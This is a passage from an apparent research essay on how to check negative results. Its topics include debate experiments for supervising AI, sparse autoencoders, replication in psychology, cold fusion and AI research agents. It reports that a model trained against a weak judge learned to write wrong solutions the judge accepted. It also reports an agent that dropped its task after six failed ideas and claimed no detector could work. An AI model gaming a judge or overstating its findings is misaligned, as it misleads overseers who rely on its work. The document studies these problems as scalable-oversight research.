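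Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the model's expected score is p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the score from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, a difference that would probably not show up in a test of a few hundred questions. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 moves it from 11 to 35 per cent. A method that adds 0.1 to p at every size would therefore look useless in a small model and valuable in a large one.

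A checker can avoid this problem by measuring the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which changes even when the score is stuck near zero. With such measures, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80 per cent of the winners at a billion weights on several benchmarks, using 0.01 per cent of the compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that loss on generic text, by contrast, correlates poorly with performance on specific tasks when developers are choosing between datasets.

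Better metrics do not remove every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some could be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Gu and others mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Learning of the facts began abruptly once the models were large enough, or once the biographies made up enough of the mixture, and both jumps appeared in the loss. The survey also cites Zhao and others, who found that models trained with different seeds can fall into two separate groups even on smooth metrics. Near such a transition, a few seeds could all land in the group without the ability.

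*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and C-Eval, jumped when pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when measured with continuous metrics. A checker can therefore find out whether the small models in an experiment ever reached that level. If none did, their failure on the task is very weak evidence about a larger model. Fitting a trend to their scores does not help, because all the scores come from before the jump.

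## Which negative results in AI safety research were later revised, and what did that take?

An experiment can also miss a real effect because of its design, which is mainly what happened in two cases from AI safety research. One involved debate, in which two advocates argue and a less informed judge decides. The other involved sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into many features that researchers hope to interpret.

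### Short debates that did not help

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems defend different answers to a question, and a judge picks one. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If that is true, a system trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

Early tests used human writers in place of AI systems. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations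 from the text. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole text in that time.

The judges worked under three conditions: with the story alone, with the story and both sides' quotations, and with the arguments as well. The researchers had chosen the wrong answers in three ways, which gives three groups of questions. In every group, the quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points.

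The gain from the quotations serves as a positive control. It shows that the judges could benefit from help and that the experiment could detect the benefit, so careless judging is a poor explanation for the null result. Parrish and colleagues wrote that the result was not strong evidence against debate in general, and suggested that judges might need to see each side answer the other.

They tested that suggestion six months later in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), for which writers added a counterargument to each of the earlier arguments. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had five minutes per judgment and could decline to answer. When they did answer, they were right 81 per cent of the time without the arguments and 78 per cent with both rounds. With a stronger incentive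 to abstain if unsure, both figures were 83 per cent.

None of these differences was significant. But the researchers tested for a difference, not equivalence, and one of their tests appears to use data from only 13 judges, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. They still concluded in their abstract that for reading comprehension questions, "debate is not a helpful format".

### A different protocol finds a benefit

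In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) kept the QuALITY stories but changed most of the protocol. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted from the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate, but each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

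Michael and colleagues also compared debate with what they call consultancy, rather than with judges who saw no arguments. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert who defends one answer, which is wrong half of the time. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies.

| | One turn (April 2022) | Two turns (October 2022) | Open-ended (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
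| Judges | 194 crowd workers | 16 freelancers chosen after a pilot | 19 people, mostly experienced debaters |
| Length of debate | One argument per side | An argument and a counterargument per side | 2.7 rounds on average |
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for 5 minutes | Only the debaters' quotations |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison condition | Story and both sides' quotations | Story and both sides' quotations | One expert, wrong half of the time |
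| Accuracy in the comparison | 72–74% | 81% of questions answered | 74% |
| Accuracy with debate | 68–72% | 78% of questions answered | 84% |
| Human effort | About 440–550 paid hours (estimated below) | Too few figures for an estimate | Nearly a year from pilots to results |

The two-turn figures are for the weaker incentive to abstain.

Taken alone, the 10-point advantage is weak evidence for overturning an earlier negative result. It is only just significant (p = 0.04), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points, and the p-value was 0.0487 when the team allowed for differences between judges. The mix of participants also differed between the conditions, because data collection began in February 2023 but the team did not develop the consultancy condition until June.

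Better evidence arrived three months later, and it also revised another null result. Michael and colleagues had also tried GPT-4 as the expert, and judges were right in 78 per cent of AI debates and 80 per cent of AI consultancies. With 87 and 76 sessions, the interval for the difference runs from 15 points against debate to about 10 in its favor. The researchers acknowledged that they might not have worked hard enough on GPT-4's prompt. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tuned the prompts and had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, from which another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges who could not see the story were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 78 per cent with consultancy.

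Khan and colleagues also measured how well people did with no help, which was 60 per cent. That figure matters because consultancy is easy to beat. A consultant who has to defend a wrong answer half of the time can leave a judge worse off than having no help. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants who argued for wrong answers deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time.

### Which change explains the difference?

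Michael and colleagues point to three differences from the earlier protocol: the open-ended length, the judge's questions and the hidden story. The evidence for length is mixed. In a quarter of the debates that their judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, which suggests that more rounds would have helped. But Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained AI debaters on QuALITY and found judges equally accurate after one turn and after two. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In preliminary tests, they also found no significant effect from letting the judge ask questions. Both studies used AI judges, and people may benefit more from a longer exchange.

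The hidden story is a better candidate. A judge with the text and five minutes can look for the answer and ignore the debaters, but a judge who can't see the text has only the debate as evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared AI judges who heard a debate with AI judges who answered directly. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

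The change of comparison could also explain much of the difference. In both 2022 experiments, the judges without arguments still had quotations picked by both sides. In 2023, the judges in the comparison condition heard from only one side. If most of the benefit of a debate comes from seeing evidence for both answers, the results are compatible, because the comparison judges already had that benefit in 2022 but not in 2023.

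Arnesen and colleagues included a condition called double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer but the consultants never respond to each other. On the questions they classed as easy, accuracy was 73.5 per cent with one consultant, 82.2 with two and 82.5 with a debate. On the hard ones it was 56.7, 62.0 and 65.7 per cent. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for nearly all of debate's gain over a single consultant on easy questions and more than half of it on hard ones.

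An experiment to settle the matter would hide the story from all the judges and give them quotations from both sides, but show the arguments to only half of them. Michael and colleagues had no group that saw quotations without arguments, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that arguments add nothing to quotations when the judge can also read the text. It does show that the broader conclusion, that debate is unhelpful for this kind of question, was overstated.

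### Does debate help when nothing is hidden?

Hiding a text from the supervisor is a convenient way to imitate an AI system that knows more than its supervisor, but a future supervisor may have all the evidence and be unable to follow it. Elasky and colleagues tested something closer to this by showing AI judges the whole problem, either a programming task or an abstract puzzle, together with a stronger model's answer. In the debates, a critic then said whether it agreed with the answer and argued its case.

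Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The changes in the other two pairings, +1.4 and −0.2 points, were not significant. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. If it also holds for people, it would help explain the results from 2022, when nearly a quarter of the crowd workers who completed a survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

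The newest test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no private text, debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant gave an answer, read one debate and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). In a separate group that read a consultancy instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

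These percentages represent a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people in the debate group, and a fall from 41 to 39 among 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group's improvement is significant, but 53 out of 92 is not significantly better than guessing. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. On final answers alone, debate was 9 points ahead, with a confidence interval from −6 to +24. The result is encouraging for debate without hidden information, but the experiment needs repeating with more people. Results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a change that was not quite significant.

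Debate was originally proposed as a way to train AI systems, and there is now some evidence on that use too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training went on. With a critic, accuracy peaked about 2 points higher and stayed there.

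This success depended on a single setting, a limit of up to 150 words on the critic's output. In preliminary runs without the limit, the critic's output kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favored long criticisms. A team that had given up after those runs would have had a sincere but misleading negative result about debate training.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

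At each step of its work, a language model holds its intermediate results in a long list of numbers, x, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild x as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of one feature. There are usually thousands of features, but only a few are active for any given text. Researchers hoped that each would match a concept that people recognize, which would help them to find out what a model is representing.

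By early 2025, several groups were asking whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped with practical tasks. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's activations. Because of this result and similar work elsewhere, the team lowered the priority of basic SAE research "for the moment". It published the finding as an informal post because it did not think the material suited a paper.

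*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on many classification datasets. SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary probes on individual datasets. To see whether these wins were useful, the researchers combined SAE probes with ordinary ones, but this did not consistently work better than combining ordinary probes alone. SAEs also seemed promising for finding mislabeled or misleading data, but simple methods then achieved similar results.

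This negative result came from revising positive ones. In the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they were misled several times by good results for SAEs, which disappeared when they looked hard for a stronger baseline. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, and they call the final results "substantially more negative" than the ones they had published a few months before. People who hope a method will work are more likely to give it a fair chance, so their negative result deserves more weight than one from a team that made a brief attempt.

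### Choosing the right feature to steer with

Researchers can also use an SAE to steer a model. To make the model write about a concept, they add a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activation x, changing it to x + αd. Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering, and reported that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

But steering requires choosing a feature, and an SAE has thousands. Four months later, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the usual method picks the wrong ones. They used a technique called the logit lens to find which words each feature makes more likely, then gave the feature two scores. The input score measures how well those words match the text on which the feature is active. The output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the feature is amplified. Features with high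 output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

A feature that responds to a concept therefore may not cause the model to write about it. Researchers who pick features based on the text that activates them can get poor steering results from an SAE that contains better features. The choice of feature needs tuning, much as ε did in the comparison of Adam with gradient descent. Arad and colleagues steered with one feature at a time and used only Gemma 2 models, so their result may not carry over to other models.

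In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) retested SAEs on the AxBench benchmark with a new procedure for selecting and labeling features. SAEs then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights. They call the paper a "partial rebuttal". Their supervised procedure learns from labeled examples, whereas part of the appeal of SAEs was that they find features without labels. Anyone who already has labels could train LoRA on them directly. The result shows that SAEs contain useful features, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best way to steer.

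Choosing which SAE features to use for steering is still an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the few features most statistically associated with a behavior consistently misses better choices. One reason may be that an SAE often splits a concept among several similar features.

None of this work on steering overturns the results on detection. A probe needs features that respond to a concept, while steering needs features that produce it, so selecting better features for steering does little to show whether an SAE can beat a linear probe. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, using artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, yet still accounted for about 71 per cent of the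 variation in the data. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong features. It is harder to tell whether this also happens in language models, because nobody has a list of their true features.

The negative results on detection apply to SAEs as they were in 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues explicitly left open the possibility that some future form of SAE might be more useful.

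### What the revisions cost

The single-turn debate experiment took roughly 440 to 550 hours of writing and judging, based on its reported figures. The published data contain 2,944 arguments. Each set of 13 or so took about an hour to write, for a total of around 220 hours. Three judges answered each of the 1,472 questions in each of the three conditions, which makes 13,248 judgments. At 60 to 90 seconds each, these took another 220 to 330 hours. The estimate leaves out recruitment, pilot judging and the researchers' own time.

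Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of human time on judgments alone, at least three times as much as the main judging in the 2022 experiment. The true ratio is probably smaller, because the 2022 team also had five pilot judges per question, who may have added 120 to 550 hours. Khan and colleagues also avoided the cost of human writers by using AI debaters.

Michael and colleagues ran only 413 sessions, about a thirtieth of the number of judgments in the single-turn experiment. But each debate needed two people who had read a story of about 28,000 characters and could argue over it for several rounds. It took nearly a year to get from the first pilots to final results, which the researchers attributed to the complexity of the design, engineering and logistics. Repeating the 2022 protocol with more judges would have been far easier, but it would only have measured the same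 null result more precisely.

Revising the negative results on steering probably took far fewer resources than revising those on debate. Arad and colleagues used SAEs that other researchers had already trained and released, and Jørgensen and Hansen could compare their scores with those on an existing benchmark. Neither group had to train a new language model or recruit a debate team. When a negative result comes with public models, data and scoring code, a skeptic can change one choice and keep the rest the same. In the debate experiments, so many things changed at once that the cause of the difference is still uncertain.

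### Why these cases say nothing about the error rate

Both cases were chosen because their negative results were later revised, so they cannot show how often negative results are wrong. Researchers do not choose at random which failures to revisit. Debate had a theoretical argument behind it and SAEs had many enthusiastic users, but methods without such support rarely get another attempt.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 negative results are wrong. If researchers retest half of the wrong ones, because the methods involved seemed promising, and only 2 per cent of the right ones, they will retest 50 wrong results and 18 right ones. Even if every retest gives the correct answer, about three quarters of the retested results will be wrong, compared with a tenth of all the negative results. Selective retesting can also make errors look rarer than they are, because a wrong negative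 result that discourages everyone will never be retested. To estimate the real rate, someone would have to draw negative results at random and retest each one with the same effort.

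## How much more than the original experiment does the check cost, and when should it stop?

The image team's negative result came from three runs. To check it, someone would have to rule out faulty code, poor settings, too few runs and too small a network. The table below uses illustrative figures to add up the compute for these checks, measured in multiples of one original run.

| Stage of the check | Cost in original runs |
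|---|---|
| Positive control, to show that the code can detect a known gain | 3 |
| Random search of the new method's settings | 59 |
| Random search of the baseline's settings | 59 |
| Equivalence test with nine runs per method | 18 |
| Three runs per method at four times the size | 96 |
| Total | 235 |

The searches assume that 5 per cent of the settings in each search space work. The equivalence test assumes a margin of 1.5 standard deviations, which is just over half a point for this team. At four times the size, each run takes the resources of about 16 original runs, so six take the resources of about 96.

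The check takes about 78 times as many runs as the experiment. Confirming a success can take far fewer. If the new method had appeared to beat the baseline by three standard deviations, four runs of each would be enough to confirm it, for a total of 8. A skeptic who doubted the baseline's tuning would add a 59-run search of its settings, bringing the total to 67. So the negative result takes 29 times as many runs to check as the success if people trust the baseline, but only 3.5 times as many if they don't.

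### What makes the bill larger or smaller

The larger network is the most expensive item, but three runs per method test it only weakly. They can rule out a difference of about one point, but not half a point. Nine runs per method at that size would cost 288 and raise the total to 427. Using a network only twice the original size instead, with three runs per method, would cost 24 and lower the total to 163.

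The size of the searches depends on how easy good settings are to find. If only 1 per cent of the settings in each space work, each search needs 299 configurations and the total rises to 715. The margin matters less here than when seeds were the only concern. Halving it to a quarter of a point takes about 35 runs per method, which brings the total to 287.

A checker often won't have to run every stage. If the positive control fails, or the search finds a configuration that clearly works, the original conclusion has lost its support and the remaining stages can wait. The check therefore takes the most work when the original team was right.

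The baseline's search may also be unnecessary. If no setting of the new method beats the baseline as it stands, tuning the baseline can only widen the gap. The search is needed if the new method comes out ahead, or if the claim is that the two are equally good. Skipping the search reduces the total to 176.

### Compute and researchers' time

The estimate covers only compute and leaves out labor, which depends little on the number of runs. One script can launch 59 configurations as easily as five. A positive control takes only three runs, but someone first has to choose a technique with a known benefit, add it to unfamiliar code and work out why it fails, which could take a week.

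Whether compute or labor costs more depends on the price of a run. As an invented example, suppose a researcher's time costs $400 a day and the check takes ten days, for a total of $4,000. If a run of a small image classifier costs $2, the full 235 runs cost $470, much less than the researcher's time. If a run of a language model costs $50,000, the compute costs $11.75 million and the researcher's pay hardly matters. The compute ratio of 78 can therefore overstate or understate the burden of a check. When people complain that a check on a small model is too expensive, they are usually short of time rather than processors.

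### Ten failed replications in psychology

The Reproducibility Project: Psychology checked 100 published findings by repeating the studies, and reported in 2015 that fewer than 40 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Gilbert and others objected that some failures came from small samples and from replicators who had not followed experts' advice. According to the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due* (2020), 171 researchers took part in a project to test that objection.

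In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) chose ten replications where the original researchers had raised concerns in advance that the replicators did not fully resolve. Only one of these replications had found a significant effect. The new teams revised each protocol and sent it to expert reviewers, who in many cases had run the original study. The teams collected data only after a journal editor had accepted the revised protocol. They also ran the old protocol again with a large sample. Both versions should now succeed if small samples had caused the failures, but only the revised version should succeed if the cause was poor design.

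One of the ten studies was about people's willingness to reconcile after a conflict. Under the old protocol, participants imagined a dispute involving an employee who had taken two weeks off for a honeymoon. The revised protocol described a student whose roommate wanted the student to move out, a situation the researchers expected undergraduates to relate to more easily.

The project collected data from 13,955 people at 59 sites. The ten original studies had 708 participants in total and the ten earlier replications had 1,030, so the project used about 13.5 times as many people as the replications it was checking. Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge several funders but give no total cost.

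Two of the revised protocols produced a significant effect, and none of the old ones did. Effect sizes here are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.11 in the earlier replications, 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones. On average, the revisions raised the correlation by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis, and neither confidence interval extended above 0.05. This is good evidence that expert review did little to increase these ten effects as a group. It significantly raised the effect in the reconciliation study, from 0.02 to 0.09, but one such result in ten comparisons could easily be chance.

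The larger samples also showed that "no effect" was too strong a conclusion for some studies. The clearest case is an eye-tracking study by Crosby and others, which originally found a correlation of 0.25 with 25 participants. The earlier replication found 0.18 with 30 people, and the two new versions found 0.15 and 0.14 with about 140 each. None of the three replications was significant alone, but together with the original they strongly suggest a small effect. Across all ten studies, the combined estimates were on average 78 per cent smaller than the original ones, and four of the combined estimates were significant.

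Ebersole and colleagues warn against concluding that expertise is useless. If the original findings were false positives, no expert could have made them replicate. The project may have selected unreliable findings by selecting replications with disputed designs. The earlier replicators had also used the original materials and sought advice. The project does show that the two most common explanations for these failures, small samples and neglected advice, were mostly wrong.

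### Google's search for cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that passing a current through palladium in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, released more heat than chemistry could explain. They suggested that atomic nuclei were fusing at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reproduce the effect, and by November a panel for the US Department of Energy had recommended against special funding for it.

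A group funded by Google reopened the question of cold fusion in 2015. Its members were about 30 students, postdoctoral researchers and staff scientists from Google, three universities and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to UBC Science's *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion* (2019). The program cost $10 million and led to 12 papers, according to Silicon Republic's *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m*. The group found no evidence of cold fusion.

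The group tested three claims, and its null results differ greatly in strength. The strongest is against the claim that nickel powder, heated in hydrogen with a lithium compound, gives off at least 10 per cent more energy than goes in. The researchers had to build a calorimeter, a device for measuring heat, that worked at up to 1,200 °C and 33 times atmospheric pressure. They designed the experiment to have a 98 per cent chance of detecting an excess of 9 per cent, usually tested each condition four times, and ran controls before and after every sample. Over 16 months they tested 420 samples. The ratio of energy out to energy in stayed at 1, give or take about 0.08. That rules out the claimed effect under the conditions they tried, but they conceded that they might not have tried the conditions that produce it.

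In another experiment, a group fired deuterium ions at a palladium wire to look for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that earlier researchers had reported. The group detected neutrons from ordinary fusion, which served as a positive control for its neutron detectors. It found no extra tritium, but that control did not test whether the separate tritium measurement was sensitive enough.

The experiment closest to the one from 1989 barely tested the claim. Some proponents say the heat appears only when palladium holds more than 0.875 hydrogen atoms per metal atom. Only one of the many electrodes the group tried in water-based cells passed that level. A purpose-built solid cell reliably held 0.81 hydrogen atoms per metal atom. The group also found errors in an earlier calibration method that made the hydrogen content look higher than it was. After several years of work, the researchers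 could not make stable samples of the material the claim was about, so their failure to see heat from palladium is very weak evidence against the claim.

Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) reports that, for this reason, the Google-funded scientists argued that dismissing the subject may have been "premature". The physicist Frank Close, who had helped try to reproduce the 1989 experiment, disagreed. He saw no theoretical reason to expect the effect and said he would withdraw his money from anyone who spent it this way. Both positions are compatible with the same data, because a claim can remain untested and still not be worth the cost of testing.

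### When to stop paying

A checker needs some way to decide whether the next stage is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the negative result is wrong, V the value of the method that people would then wrongly abandon, f the fraction of such errors that a stage would catch, and c the cost of the stage. The stage is worth paying for only if

f × p × V > c.

Suppose p is 20 per cent and the method, if it works, is worth 1,000 runs to the people who would use it. The expected loss from abandoning it without a check is then 200 runs. The full check takes 235 runs, so it isn't worth doing in full even if it would catch every error. But a 59-run search that catches half of the errors is worth doing, because it prevents an average loss of 100 runs.

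If a stage finds nothing wrong, the negative result becomes more credible and the next stage has less to save. The new probability of error is

p(1 − f) / (1 − fp).

The table applies this to the image team's result, one stage at a time. The fractions caught are invented.

| Stage | Cost | Chance that the result is wrong beforehand | Errors the stage would catch | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
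| Positive control | 3 | 20% | 10% | 20 |
| Search of the method's settings | 59 | 18% | 50% | 92 |
| Equivalence test | 18 | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| Four times the size | 96 | 8% | 100% at best | 83 at most |

The checker should stop after 80 runs, before the last stage, because even a perfect test at the larger size would save less than it costs. The runs already done don't affect this decision, since stopping would not bring them back. The checker has not proved that the method fails, because there is still an 8 per cent chance that it works.

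A change in V or p can easily reverse the decision. With p at 20 per cent, the full check is worth considering if the method is worth more than 1,175 runs. A method that would save a large company even 1 per cent of its training compute could be worth far more than that. With p at 5 per cent and V back at 1,000, the 59-run search would save only 25 runs, so the checker shouldn't begin it.

Estimating p is the hard part. Ebersole and colleagues asked researchers to bet on which of the 20 protocols would produce a significant effect. The 31 traders expected about three in ten of both the old and the revised protocols to succeed, but their prices barely correlated with the outcomes (0.07). Markets on earlier replication projects did much better, with an average correlation of 0.58, but this one was small and had only two successes to predict. A checker who estimates p at 20 per cent should still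 test whether the decision would be the same at 5 or 40 per cent.

The uncertainty is much greater for cold fusion. If a working process were worth a trillion dollars, a $10 million program that was certain to find it would break even at a probability of 1 in 100,000. Nobody can say whether the true probability is above or below that. The program also could not have caught every error, because it never reliably made the palladium it needed. Close and the group mainly disagree about p, so the formula does not settle their argument. What the group learned about measuring heat and storing hydrogen in metals may be a better justification for the money, since it was useful whether or not cold fusion exists.

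The person who runs a check also rarely receives all of V. If the checker's own laboratory would gain only a tenth of the method's value, the 59-run search saves it only 10 runs on average, so it will sensibly decline, even though the search would benefit the field. Karl and colleagues observe that researchers have little reason to reimplement and benchmark existing methods when proposing a new one is more likely to get them published. They want funders to set aside money for replication, and conferences and journals to publish replications.

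### Why the cheap stages come first

A stage that takes few runs is worthwhile even if it catches very few errors. The three-run positive control is worthwhile if it catches more than 1.5 per cent of errors. It also protects the later runs, which are wasted if the code is broken. If there is a one in ten chance that the shared code is broken, starting the other 232 runs without a control wastes about 23 of them on average.

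The number of runs alone isn't enough to decide the order of the stages, though. The equivalence test takes less than a third as many runs as the search, yet it comes later in the table because the search decides which configuration to test. A checker who ran the equivalence test first would get a precise measurement of the copied settings, but would have to repeat the test if the search found better ones. Where two stages don't depend on each other, the one that catches more errors per run should go first.

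The order of the checks can also depend on labor. When runs are nearly free but a good positive control would take a week to write, it may make sense to run a random search in the meantime and accept that the results might be useless.

### Narrower claims cost less and are worth less

The other way to reduce the number of runs is to claim less. The image team could claim only that its method gives no gain of about half a point with the baseline's settings. That requires a positive control and an equivalence test, which together take 21 runs. Extending the claim to the whole search space raises the total to 80, and extending it to networks four times as large raises it to 176, even with the weak three-run test.

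The 21-run claim is useful mainly to someone about to try the method with exactly those settings. The nickel experiment has the same limitation. Others can use the published calorimeter design to check the claim of "no excess above about 8 per cent in these 420 samples", but a proponent can accept that claim and suggest a different powder.

A narrow claim is still better than an unsupported broad one, since readers can see which stages nobody has run. A later paper misleads readers if it cites "no gain with the baseline's settings" as "does not work".

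### What the original team can report

The original team can cut the cost of a later check while spending almost nothing itself, because it already has most of what a checker needs on its computers.

The most valuable item is a record of every trial, with its settings, seed and score, including the runs that crashed. Suppose the team had done the 59-run search itself. With the record, a checker could rerun five of those configurations at random, repeat the positive control and carry out the equivalence test, for 26 runs instead of 80. The checker would have to trust the entries that weren't rerun. Five random reruns would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one wrong entry if half the entries were wrong, but only about a 41 per cent chance if a tenth were.

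The record should also give the search space, meaning the range of each setting and whether the team sampled it uniformly or on a log scale. A list of trials alone does not show which values the team could have drawn but didn't. A checker who knows the ranges and suspects that good settings lie outside them can start there.

The team should also report its equivalence margin, when it chose that margin, and the results of its positive controls. It should include the code for those controls, since that code is often the most laborious part of the check.

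Learning curves, which plot the score during training, take up little space and can change which stage comes next. If the new method was still improving quickly when training stopped, longer training is worth testing before a larger search. A curve that collapses early suggests a bug or a learning rate that is far too high.

Some of Karl and colleagues' proposals would encourage these records, although they do not ask for them. They consider open, easily usable code even more important for negative results than for positive ones, because readers of a surprising failure need to know that poor implementation did not cause it. They also want an analysis of why the method failed or, if the team has none, at least an intuition and some questions for others to pursue.

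They also suggest that reviewers first judge a paper's idea and experimental design without seeing the results. Many Labs 5 used a similar procedure. This also helps with null results, because a team that has to describe its experiment before anyone knows the outcome can commit to a margin and a search space that it cannot later adjust to fit the scores.

Karl and colleagues argue for publishing negative results partly to reduce waste. They compare the field to a reinforcement learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback, so groups keep using compute on ideas that others have already tried. They would like papers about successful methods to mention what failed along the way, but they don't want reviewers to reward this, since authors might then invent "fake failures". Winners of machine learning competitions can more easily be candid about failures because their papers are sure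 to be published.

A mistaken negative result also does more harm if it is published, because it may lead everyone, not just one team, to abandon a method that works. V is therefore larger, and more stages of the check are worth doing.

They argue that a predictable failure is seldom worth publishing, and that reviewers should consider how surprising a negative result is. But a surprising failure is more likely to be a mistake, because people had good reason to expect success. Suppose, as before, that a coding error makes one working method in five fail. If experts gave the method a 20 per cent chance of working beforehand, a failure leaves a 5 per cent chance that it works, compared with 44 per cent if they gave it an 80 per cent chance. Journals that select for surprise will therefore tend to publish the negative results that most need checking, and their reviewers should ask for the positive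 control and the search before accepting them.

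## What changes when AI agents produce the negative results?

AI agents that run experiments could do many of the checks that people skip for lack of time. They also test and abandon ideas of their own, and someone has to decide whether to trust those negative results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as they would a submission to the NeurIPS conference. Both main runs used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, extra credit for graphics processors and full access to the web.

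### Six failed ideas and a universal conclusion

One question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as hospital records. TabPFN reads labeled rows together with new, unlabeled ones and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without further training. Its predictions can get worse without warning if the new rows differ from the labeled ones. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly, such as when someone converts a column from miles to kilometers. The alarm could use the model's internal activity and had to exploit a distinctive feature of this kind of model.

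The agent considered six approaches and discarded all of them within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It never changed course. It argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the failure. AI reviewers gave the paper a weak reject in each of ten rounds of revision, and the agent finished with 59 per cent of its budget for model calls unspent. Viet Nguyen, who led the original paper, gave the agent's paper 1 out of 6, the lowest possible score.

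Nguyen objected mainly to the "huge leap" from a few failed signals to the claim that no signal could work. The failures were probably real, since Nguyen had experience with such signals and agreed that they don't help. But six failures support a universal claim very weakly. Even if the agent had drawn its six detectors at random from all possible ones, the failures would be consistent with up to 39 per cent of detectors working, at 95 per cent confidence. If each test had only a 50 per cent chance of identifying a working detector, that figure would rise to 79 per cent. A single agent had also designed all six by hand, so they were not a random sample.

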